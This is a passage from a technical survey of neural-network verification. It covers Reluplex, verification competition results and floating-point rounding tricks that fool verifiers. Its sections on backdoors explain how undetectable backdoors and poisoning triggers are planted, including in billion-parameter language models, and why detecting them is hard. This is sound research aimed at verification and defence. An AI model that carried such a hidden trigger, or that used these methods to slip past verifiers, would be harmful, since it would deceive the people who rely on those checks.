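Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested situations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a tool that can rule out such errors. They checked ten properties, for example that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Some properties applied to one network and others to most of them, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 checks, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The finished checks took a total of about ten days of computing. One property took an average of five minutes per network, while another took 50 hours on a single network.

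Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned one property, and the team later judged this behaviour acceptable. In the other violation, a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

A network with 300 ReLU units has $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active units, but Reluplex considered very few of them. For the first property, it needed about 37,000 splits per network, each trying a unit first as active and then as inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined the states of all the others.

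Tools now verify the same networks in seconds. The 2026 verification competition used 186 checks based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved them all, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Part of the improvement comes from graphics processors, and part from better methods.

### Bounding and splitting

The strongest current tools combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound. A typical tool works like this:

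1. Search for a violation by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that brings the output closer to the forbidden region. If this succeeds, stop.
2. Starting from the allowed inputs, compute a range for every unit's weighted sum, layer by layer. A unit whose range is entirely positive is always active, and one whose range is entirely negative is always inactive. The rest are undecided.
3. If the range for the output excludes every violation, this case is finished.
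4. Otherwise, choose an undecided unit, make one case in which it is active and one in which it is inactive, and go back to step 2 for each.

The process has to end, because once no unit is undecided, a single linear program settles the case.

Katz and colleagues use a network with two ReLU units as an example. It has one input and computes

$$N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and we want to verify that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both units are undecided. Trying every combination of active and inactive units means solving four linear programs, and each further undecided unit would double that number.

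The simplest way to compute ranges treats each unit separately. Each weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1 and the total is at most 2. This doesn't prove the claim, so the tool splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's sum, $-x$, is then never positive, so that unit is inactive and the output is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, $x$ lies between −1 and 0, so the second unit's sum is never negative and the output is again at most 1. Neither case requires a split on the second unit, so the tool checks two cases instead of four.

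A tighter bound makes even this split unnecessary. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU$(z) \leq (z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$N(x) \leq \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The simple ranges gave 2 because they allow both units to reach their maximum together, although one needs $x = 1$ and the other $x = -1$. The straight lines are written in terms of $x$, so $x$ cancels.

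The lines are not always this tight. At $x = 0$ they allow an output of 1, although the true output is 0. In a deep network, such errors widen the ranges in later layers, which leaves more units undecided. Thirty undecided units can produce a billion cases, but there are usually far fewer because each split also narrows the ranges of other units. Current tools adjust the lines to get the tightest bound they can, and process many cases at once on a graphics processor. When a network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, PyRAT can cut the set of inputs into smaller boxes instead of splitting on units.

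### The 2026 competition

Developers of verification tools have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The latest results, from July 2026, appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

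The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94% of the total. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved.

The 94% figure depends on the mix of instances. Nearly a third come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the winner's share is 91%. The table shows how much the results vary.

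| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Question | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Do all points in a box around a sentence's variants get the right label? | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable throughout a range of situations? | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | Does a safety condition hold in every state of a controlled system? | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
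| VGG16 | 138 million | Can small changes to a picture change its label? | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | The same | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its instances allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most units in the same state. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but attention involves operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. For the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to −1 or 1, the tools found violations in all 36 instances they solved and did not prove robustness for any image.

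Many instances need no splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a violation, tries to prove the property from bounds alone, and stops if both fail. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. The share would be higher if some of the image benchmarks had not excluded pictures that simple bounds could handle.

A wrong proof can also go unnoticed. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the input the tool supplies. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply it, and the organisers accept the answer unless another tool finds a genuine violation. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's creators had removed the pictures for which they could find violations, so a wrong proof would be hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues'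 longer-term goals include proofs that others can check. Such proofs can be long because they may have to cover every case the tool considered.

### Local and global properties

Nothing in the competition comes close to verifying a whole language model. Some open language models have about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. They are also transformers, and the image transformers in the table have only two or three layers.

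Most of the image results are also local, meaning that they concern small changes to one given input. Allowing larger changes can make verification much slower, because it leaves more units undecided. Katz and colleagues checked whether one ACAS Xu network gave the same advice when each input changed slightly from a given starting point. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05, and four hours for 0.1.

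A local proof covers a huge number of inputs, but only a tiny share of all possible inputs. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may change by up to 2, a proof for one picture covers about $10^{2147}$ of the roughly $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. Most possible pictures are meaningless noise, but a new photograph of a dog will almost certainly fall outside every region verified so far. A developer can run the verifier on each new photograph to get a guarantee for it, but cannot get that guarantee in advance.

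Global robustness requires that no small change to *any* input has a large effect on the output. Reluplex can check this by comparing two copies of the network, but this doubles the number of ReLU units, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks.

Tools can settle properties that cover all possible inputs when a network has few input variables. The networks in the Cersyve benchmark control simple physical systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 instances. In 2026 the competition introduced a format for properties that compare several runs or several networks. One benchmark in this format tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found violations in all 50 instances.

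### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training pictures. Certified training also computes the range of each output over all small changes to a picture, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those ranges allow. This favours weights for which bound propagation gives tight results.

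Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with a recent version of this method. The second accuracy column counts a picture only if the network labels it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 labels.

| Pictures and largest allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with proof | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
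|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss of accuracy is substantial, especially for larger input changes. Verification accounts for only part of this loss, because making a network robust can lower its accuracy even when nobody tries to verify it.

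Verification time has also become an obstacle to improving these networks. Nobody can tell from the first two rows whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The verifier proved that 60.3% of pictures were robust for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one, but if all the undecided pictures were robust too, the figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%. Across all six networks in the study, the verifier failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 pictures.

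### Exact arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail for the network that runs, because the computer rounds its results. The rounded result can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds it down to $2^{53}$. Reordering the sum as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

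Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build networks that mislead verifiers. They added a unit that computes one of these sums to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The unit's output depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and it can switch the rest of the network to wrong answers. One of these networks labels 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

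Another version of the unit adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$, and then subtracts $2^{53}$, which gives 512. If the computer instead starts with $2^{53}$, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which triggers the wrong answers. A computer may use either order, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and software libraries rearrange sums for speed.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in a network that reacts to precision and in the one with 512 ones, but caught it in an easier version that also reacts to the order of addition. Across eight ordinary software and hardware setups, the network with 512 ones never misbehaved. The easier version misbehaved in several, and with batches of ten images it failed on a CPU but worked on a GPU.

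More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the proof would still be about a different function from the one that runs. If the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order and precision, a verifier can be sound by following the same steps. If the order can vary, the verifier has to account for the worst order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which many quantised networks use, makes rounding errors easier to bound.

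These attacks require someone to choose the weights maliciously, but ordinary rounding can also break a property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, $x/(|x| + 1)$, which some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output always rises with $x$, but in 32-bit arithmetic the output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

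One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical definition. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verification tools on 912 small C programs whose correct answers were known. The programs included single functions, single layers and whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Several tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test came out, so part of the problem may be that their developers had not designed them for neural networks.

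The competition has a related difficulty judging violations very close to the limit. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for an input that only nearly violated it. Since 2026, an input that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

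### Easy instances and hard ones

Even on the easiest of these networks, verifying takes much longer than running. Running an ACAS Xu network on one input takes about 13,000 multiplications, or 13 millionths of a second at a billion multiplications per second. PyRAT typically took 1.5 seconds to check the first property, about 100,000 times as long, even with a graphics processor.

This is still far less than the time needed to try every list of active units. It does not conflict with the theorem that safety is coNP-complete, because that theorem is about how the work grows over all networks, and no finite set of solved instances can refute it. Small networks taken from hardness proofs can also be easy to verify. One competition benchmark translates random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, and four tools solved all 100 instances, half of which were unsatisfiable.

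How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. Given three times the usual time limit, the two best tools solved all 120 instances in the benchmark based on it. SuperSimple, which never splits, solved only 52. Certified training makes verification easier by searching for weights that are easy to bound, though it usually changes the function too.

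One can also construct a network of moderate size that no known tool could verify. A circuit can multiply two 1,024-bit numbers and output 1 if the product equals a given 2,048-bit number. With the gates from the section on Boolean circuits, this takes roughly ten million ReLU units with two or three nonzero weights each, so the network has fewer parameters than VGG16. If neither input may be 1, the network can output 1 exactly when the given number has two factors of that size. Fast tests can sometimes settle this by showing that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. But a tool that also produced the input, as competition rules require for a violation, would find the factors and could break RSA encryption, which is widely used.

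## Backdoors and faulty weights

A network has a backdoor if a certain pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes it give an output that an attacker chose. In a standard example, a small patch of fixed pixels in one corner of a picture forces the same label whatever the rest of the picture shows. The question of whether a network has a backdoor has two quantifiers, because it asks whether there exists a trigger that works for all pictures, while robustness has only one, over all small changes to a given picture.

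### Deciding whether a trigger exists

Wurm defines trigger detection for a given network, target label and set of allowed inputs. The patch is a fixed set of input positions, and each position can take finitely many values. The problem is to decide whether

$$\text{there exists a trigger } \tau \text{ such that for all allowed } x,\ N(x \text{ with } \tau \text{ written over the patch}) \text{ has the target label.}$$

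Wurm proves that this problem is complete for Sigma-2-P, the class of "there exists, for all" problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is in this class because a trigger is short enough to write down and checking a given trigger is an ordinary verification problem in coNP.

The hardness proof uses the clause-counting network from the section on feedforward ReLU networks. It starts from a formula with two groups of variables, $u$ and $v$, and the question whether some setting of the $u$ variables makes the formula false for every setting of the $v$ variables. This question is complete for Sigma-2-P. The reduction has three steps:

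1. Build the clause-counting network for the formula. Its output $M$ is the number of satisfied clauses, out of $m$, when the inputs are zeros and ones.
2. Add a second output that always equals $m - \frac{1}{2}$. The network gives label 1 if $M$ is at least this large, and label 2 otherwise.
3. Let the patch consist of the inputs for the $u$ variables, with 0 and 1 as the possible values, and let label 2 be the target.

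If some setting of the $u$ variables makes the formula impossible to satisfy, $M$ is at most $m - 1$ whatever the other inputs are, so the setting is a trigger. If there is no such setting, every patch leaves some input on which $M$ reaches $m$ and the network gives label 1, so no trigger exists.

For example, (u OR v) AND (u OR NOT v) has two clauses and therefore a threshold of 1.5. If $u$ is 0, the clauses reduce to $v$ and NOT $v$, so $M$ never exceeds 1 and the label is always 2, which makes the value 0 a trigger.

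### Calling a robustness verifier many times

A tool that checks whether a property holds for all inputs can find triggers by testing each possible pattern. A patch of 3 by 3 black-and-white pixels has 512 patterns, so 512 calls are enough, although each call has to cover every picture that contains the pattern. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

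Wurm shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can always succeed with polynomially many verifier calls and polynomial time between them. This holds even if the method uses other questions and chooses each one based on earlier answers. A robustness verifier solves a coNP problem, so a method that succeeded within these limits would put all of Sigma-2-P in P<sup>NP</sup>, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Because such an algorithm can also reverse its final answer, "there exists, for all" problems and "for all, there exists" problems would then form the same class, and one could reduce any longer alternation of quantifiers to two.

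A practical way around this is to check a sample instead of all pictures. Whether one trigger works on all of five given pictures is a single reachability question about five copies of the network that share a trigger, so it is in NP. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) checks sets of pictures in this way for a given trigger shape and target label, and combines the results in a statistical test. A trigger that works on 90% of pictures works on all of five random pictures about 59% of the time. So if most samples of five have no common trigger, there is probably no trigger that works on 90% of pictures. This guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, and it does not cover triggers with a lower success rate.

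### Triggers with real values

Letting a trigger take any real value can change whether one exists. The formula (u OR v) AND (NOT u OR NOT v) is true when exactly one of $u$ and $v$ is true. Whether $u$ is 0 or 1, some $v$ satisfies both clauses, so neither value is a trigger. But at $u = \frac{1}{2}$ the clause-counting network treats both $u$ and NOT $u$ as false. One clause then requires $v$ to be true and the other requires it to be false, so $M$ is at most 1 and the label is always 2.

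The table gives the largest value of $M$ over all $v$. A patch value is a trigger if this is below 1.5.

| Formula | $u = 0$ | $u = \frac{1}{2}$ | $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u OR v) AND (u OR NOT v) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (u OR v) AND (NOT u OR NOT v) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Many detection tools search for triggers by gradually adjusting real numbers. Wurm suggests this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation is most convincing for inputs that can only be on or off. An 8-bit pixel can have the value 127/255, which is close enough to 1/2 to be a usable trigger for the second formula.

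Trigger detection with real values is still in Sigma-2-P, by the quantifier rule from the section on feedforward ReLU networks. Wurm leaves open whether it is also Sigma-2-P-hard, because the reduction above fails for real values, but a small addition repairs the reduction. Moving a patch value a distance $d$ from 0 or 1 towards 1/2 lowers each clause's value by at most $2d$, and therefore $M$ by at most $2md$. If the network adds $2md$ to $M$ for each such value, a fractional trigger can force label 2 only if rounding it to zeros and ones gives a trigger that also does. In the second formula, $u = \frac{1}{2}$ now adds 2 to $M$, which gives label 1. Real values therefore change which networks have triggers, but not the complexity class of the problem.

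### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

Wurm's theorem concerns the worst case, which may differ from the backdoors that attackers plant. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove results about planted backdoors instead. They consider a client, such as a bank, that pays a company to train a classifier. A dishonest company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the output it wants. The two main theorems state that no polynomial-time detector can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, under these conditions:

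| What the detector can use | Which classifiers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Those from any training method | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Those with one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |

The one-way functions here must be hard to invert even on typical inputs. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a white-box result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that it is hard to find a large group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a random network. The researchers call the white-box results a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive further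 training.

These theorems also limit robustness verification. Suppose that honest training with random cosine units produced only robust classifiers. In the backdoored versions, a slight change to any input can alter the output, so a sound verifier must never certify them as robust. If it often certified the honest ones, it could be used to detect backdoors, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do under the lattice assumption. So any sound polynomial-time verifier must fail to certify almost all of the honest classifiers, even though they are robust.

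Making a network with a hidden property can thus be easy even when recognising one is infeasible. Neither this result nor Wurm's implies the other. Wurm's could be true even if every planted backdoor were easy to find, and the backdoor result does not establish the exact complexity class of the worst case. The backdoor result also needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P could differ from NP even if every function were easy to invert on typical inputs.

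It may be possible to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages a classifier's outputs over randomly altered copies of the input. The method works if the attacker's changes are much smaller than the random ones, but larger random changes make the classifier less accurate.

Whether a defender can detect triggers also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples, which indicate the inputs that should trigger the hidden behaviour. If training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise triggers. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to get a working trigger detector. A trigger rule too hard to learn from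 examples would defeat this defence, but the attacker could not install it through labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules with a secret key. With an easy rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they got more examples, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and getting these may be the hardest part in practice. It does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which do not rely on labels.

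### When the weights are uncertain

In all these problems, the network's weights are exact, but the weights stored in hardware can differ from the intended ones. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store every weight approximately. Wurm lets each weight lie anywhere in a small interval around its intended value, and asks whether some choice of weights and some allowed input produce an output in a bad region.

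Treating even a few weights as unknown, along with the input, makes the arithmetic different from that of reachability. Multiplying an unknown input $x$ by a known weight of 3 gives $3x$, which is linear. If the weight $w$ is also unknown, the product is $wx$, and after another layer it may be $w_1w_2x$. Linear programming cannot handle such products in general, and the quantifier rule does not cover them.

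The effect is clearest in networks without non-linearity, where each unit outputs its weighted sum. With exact weights, such a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and linear programming solves all the usual verification problems in polynomial time. If the weights are uncertain, verification requires deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

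### The existential theory of the reals

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by AND, OR and NOT. For example, do any $x$ and $y$ satisfy both $x^2 + y^2 \leq 1$ and $x \geq 1/2$? The class ∃ℝ (pronounced "exists R") contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved in *The Art Gallery Problem is ∃ℝ-complete* (2017) that one complete problem is deciding whether a given number of guards can watch every point of a gallery with straight walls.

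*Beyond Bits* (Miltzow, 2026) describes ∃ℝ as a version of NP in which certificates can contain real numbers and the checker does exact arithmetic. NP lies inside ∃ℝ because polynomials can express SAT, using the equation $x(x-1) = 0$ to force a variable to be 0 or 1. It is doubtful that ∃ℝ lies inside NP, because real solutions can be too long to write down. For example, 31 short equations can set one variable to 2 and each later variable to the square of the one before, which gives the last variable about a billion binary digits. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) notes that nobody has ruled out NP = ∃ℝ, but most researchers consider it unlikely.

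John Canny showed in 1988 that ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, and this remained the best general upper bound until autumn 2026. In *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, Meiburg (2026) gives a proof that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a series of classes inside PSPACE built from questions about whether most possible certificates are valid. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. OpenAI released a similar proof on October 6, with a weaker bound on the level of the hierarchy. The counting hierarchy contains the polynomial hierarchy, so these results do not show whether ∃ℝ lies in the polynomial hierarchy.

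### A fault at the square root of two

Wurm proves that finding a fault in the weights is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks without any non-linearity. The proof starts from a complete problem with only two kinds of equation, $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$, in which each variable has to lie in a given short interval between 1/2 and 2. As an example, take the equations $b + b = a$ and $ab = 1$. Their only positive solution is $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = \sqrt{2}/2$. The corresponding network has one input, fixed at 1, and four units:

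- Unit A receives the input through a weight $p$ between 1.4 and 1.5, so its value is $p$.
- Unit B receives the input through a weight $r$ between 0.7 and 0.8, so its value is $r$.
- Unit C receives the input through a weight $q$ between 0.7 and 0.8, so its value is $q$.
- Unit D receives the value of A through the same weight $q$, so its value is $pq$.

The bad region consists of outputs with $C = B$, $D = 1$ and $B + B = A$. The first condition makes $q = r$, so the second becomes $pr = 1$, and the third is $2r = p$. The network therefore reaches the bad region only if $p = \sqrt{2}$. Every number in the problem's description is rational, but any fault that reaches the bad region must include an irrational number.

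All values in this network are positive, so replacing its units with ReLU units does not change its output. For a network with $P$ weights, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if no weight can move by more than $1/P^c$, for any constant $c$. With a million weights and $c = 2$, this limit is one trillionth. The opposite question, whether a ReLU network is safe for all weights in their intervals and all allowed inputs, is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of problems in ∃ℝ.

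Wurm concludes that weight uncertainty puts verification outside the polynomial hierarchy, but this depends on the unproven assumption that ∃ℝ does not lie inside that hierarchy. The proof also relies on hitting an exact target, which can require a weight of exactly $\sqrt{2}$, and a random fault has no chance of producing one. If a fault takes the output well inside the bad region, one can round the faulty weights to a moderate number of digits and use them as a certificate, so searching only for such faults is in NP.

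Bit flips in digital memory are also easier in this respect, because a stored weight has only finitely many possible values and a certificate can list the faulty ones. There may still be too many combinations to try. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single flips and about 32 trillion pairs of flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) instead represents the possible flips symbolically and bounds the outputs they can cause. Its tool aims either to prove that no attack of a given kind exists or to identify every vulnerable weight.

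### Shared weights and separate ones

The example uses the weight $q$ on two connections, and Wurm's proof depends on this sharing. Sharing is common in practice, since convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same weights at many positions. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight belongs to only one connection and has its own interval.

In that case the products can be eliminated. Suppose that a ReLU unit outputs $y$, which is never negative, and that the weight on one of its connections lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The connection then carries some amount $s$ with

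$$0.9y \leq s \leq 1.1y$$

Conversely, every $s$ in this range is possible, because if $y$ is positive the weight can be $s/y$, and if $y$ is 0 then so is $s$. We can therefore treat $s$ as the unknown instead of the weight, which leaves only linear conditions. If inputs or units can be negative, a certificate can also list their signs. This puts the problem in NP, so methods for exact weights can be extended to it. The substitution fails when two connections share a weight, because the same weight must then produce both values of $s$. It also fails when the specification relates separate weights to each other, and Wurm shows that the problem is then ∃ℝ-complete again.

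Wurm also leaves open the case of a single faulty weight. The substitution settles it if the weight belongs to one connection, but not if several connections share it. Another open question is whether checking safety for all possible weights is ∀ℝ-complete for networks without non-linearity. The proof for ReLU networks relies on ReLU units to combine several exact conditions into one output.

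## Transformers with finite precision and language models with finite memory

Real networks store their weights with finite precision and run on machines with finite memory, so the undecidability results for networks that can simulate any program do not apply to them directly. Verifying quantised feedforward networks is still NP-complete, however. Transformers and recurrent networks can be harder to verify because the same weights can process texts of any length. Depending on the limits on text length and running time, verifying them can be anything from NP-complete to undecidable.

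### One pass over a text of any length

The simplified transformer of Bergsträßer and colleagues reads a text once and accepts or rejects it. It first replaces each symbol with a list of numbers, and then applies two kinds of layer:

- In an attention layer, each position computes a score for every position from the two lists of numbers, picks the single position with the highest score, and combines that position's numbers with its own. A layer may allow only earlier positions, or only later ones. If several positions tie, the layer takes either the leftmost or the rightmost.
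- In a ReLU layer, one chosen number at each position becomes 0 if it is negative.

The transformer uses a strict form of hard attention, in which each position copies from exactly one position. It accepts the text if a certain weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive.

Running such a transformer takes little computation. On a text of $L$ symbols, an attention layer computes at most $L^2$ scores. The numbers also stay short, because copying a value does not add digits to it as averaging over a long text can. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed depends only on the transformer, not on the length of the text.

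Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. This is the basic verification problem if accepting represents something a developer wants to rule out. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

### Counting with attention

The problem is so hard because a small transformer can check a very long numbered list. Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example with numbers of $N = 4$ bits, in which the transformer accepts only texts of the form

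$$0000a_1\#0001a_2\#0010a_3\#\cdots\#1111a_{16}\#$$

Each $a_i$ is one of the letters a, b and c, and only certain letters may follow each other: b after a, a or c after b, and b after c. The transformer checks this as follows:

1. Each # collects the four bits of its own block, using one attention layer per bit.
2. Each # then attends to the nearest # on its left and compares the two numbers. The new number is one higher if some bit has changed from 0 to 1, every bit to the right of it has changed from 1 to 0, and every bit to the left is the same. An example is the step from 0111 to 1000.
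3. Each letter attends to the nearest letter on its left and checks that the pair is allowed.
4. The first number has to be 0000 and the last 1111.
5. The last position looks for any position where a check failed, and the transformer accepts if there is none.

Every accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. For numbers of $N$ bits, the transformer's size is polynomial in $N$, but an accepted text has $(N+2) \cdot 2^N$ symbols, which is about 23 million when $N = 20$.

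So far the shortest accepted text is only exponentially long. To make it longer, Bergsträßer and colleagues restart the count at zero after it reaches its maximum, so that the text consists of many rows, each with $2^N$ numbered blocks. Each block now holds a tile instead of a letter. A tile is a square with a number on each of its four sides, and sides that touch must have the same number, both within a row and between consecutive rows. The left neighbour is easy to find because it belongs to the nearest earlier #. To find the tile in the same column of the previous row, the transformer uses an attention score that counts how many bits of an earlier block's number match the current block's number. Only blocks in the same column match in all $N$ bits, and the nearest of these is in the previous row.

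A standard translation turns the rules of a Turing machine into a set of tiles, so that each row shows the machine's tape at one moment and the sides match only if every row follows from the one before. A small transformer can therefore check the full record of a computation on a tape with $2^N$ cells. The transformer accepts at least one text exactly when the machine accepts. This works for any machine with exponential memory, so deciding whether a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-hard.

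The same method gives transformers of size polynomial in $n$ whose shortest accepted text is doubly exponentially long in $n$. The encoded machine uses its tape as a binary counter with $2^n$ bits and counts from all zeros to all ones. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, and every step adds a row to the record. For $n = 4$, the counter has 16 bits and the record has at least 65,536 rows. For $n = 10$, the counter has 1,024 bits and the record has more than $10^{308}$ rows.

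For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer. Deciding whether some text satisfies such a formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, so the method needs at most exponential memory.

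Because an EXPSPACE-complete problem lies outside PSPACE, this gap between running and verifying exists whether or not P equals NP. An unsafe ReLU network always has a short input that shows it is unsafe, but here the shortest bad text may be too long to write down. No other kind of short certificate can always exist either, because the problem would then be in NP and therefore in PSPACE.

The result depends on the kind of attention. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and must use the first match in the text rather than the nearest, the problem is in NEXP, which is probably smaller than EXPSPACE. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* explains that multiplying all the scores by a large constant lets softmax attention imitate hard attention, because nearly all the weight then goes to the highest score. But this doesn't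 break ties, and the counter in the hardness proof relies on attention to the nearest of many positions with equal scores. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact softmax transformers with fixed precision can be. They also point out that the hardness proof needs transformers that encode huge counters, and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot do this and may be easier to verify. The evidence on whether training ever produces such compact transformers is mixed.

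### Recurrent networks with fixed precision

A recurrent network also reads texts of any length, but it has to carry everything it remembers from one symbol to the next. A network with $D$ units that each store $k$ bits has at most $2^{kD}$ states, so it is a finite automaton. With $k = 16$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the limit is $2^{16000}$ states, a number with 4,817 digits.

If the network accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer symbols than there are states. A longer text would bring the network back to an earlier state, and the network would still accept the text with the part in between removed. The shortest accepted text is therefore at most exponentially long, compared with doubly exponentially long for the transformers above.

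Deciding whether there is such a text also takes little memory. To check whether the network can get from state $A$ to state $B$ in at most $2^m$ steps, an algorithm can try every possible halfway state $C$ and check whether $A$ leads to $C$ and $C$ leads to $B$ in at most $2^{m-1}$ steps each. It does these two checks in the same way, one after the other, reusing the same memory. For the network with 1,000 units, there are 16,000 levels of halving, and each stores one halfway state of 16,000 bits, for a total of 32 megabytes. However, the number of steps the algorithm takes could have about 77 million digits.

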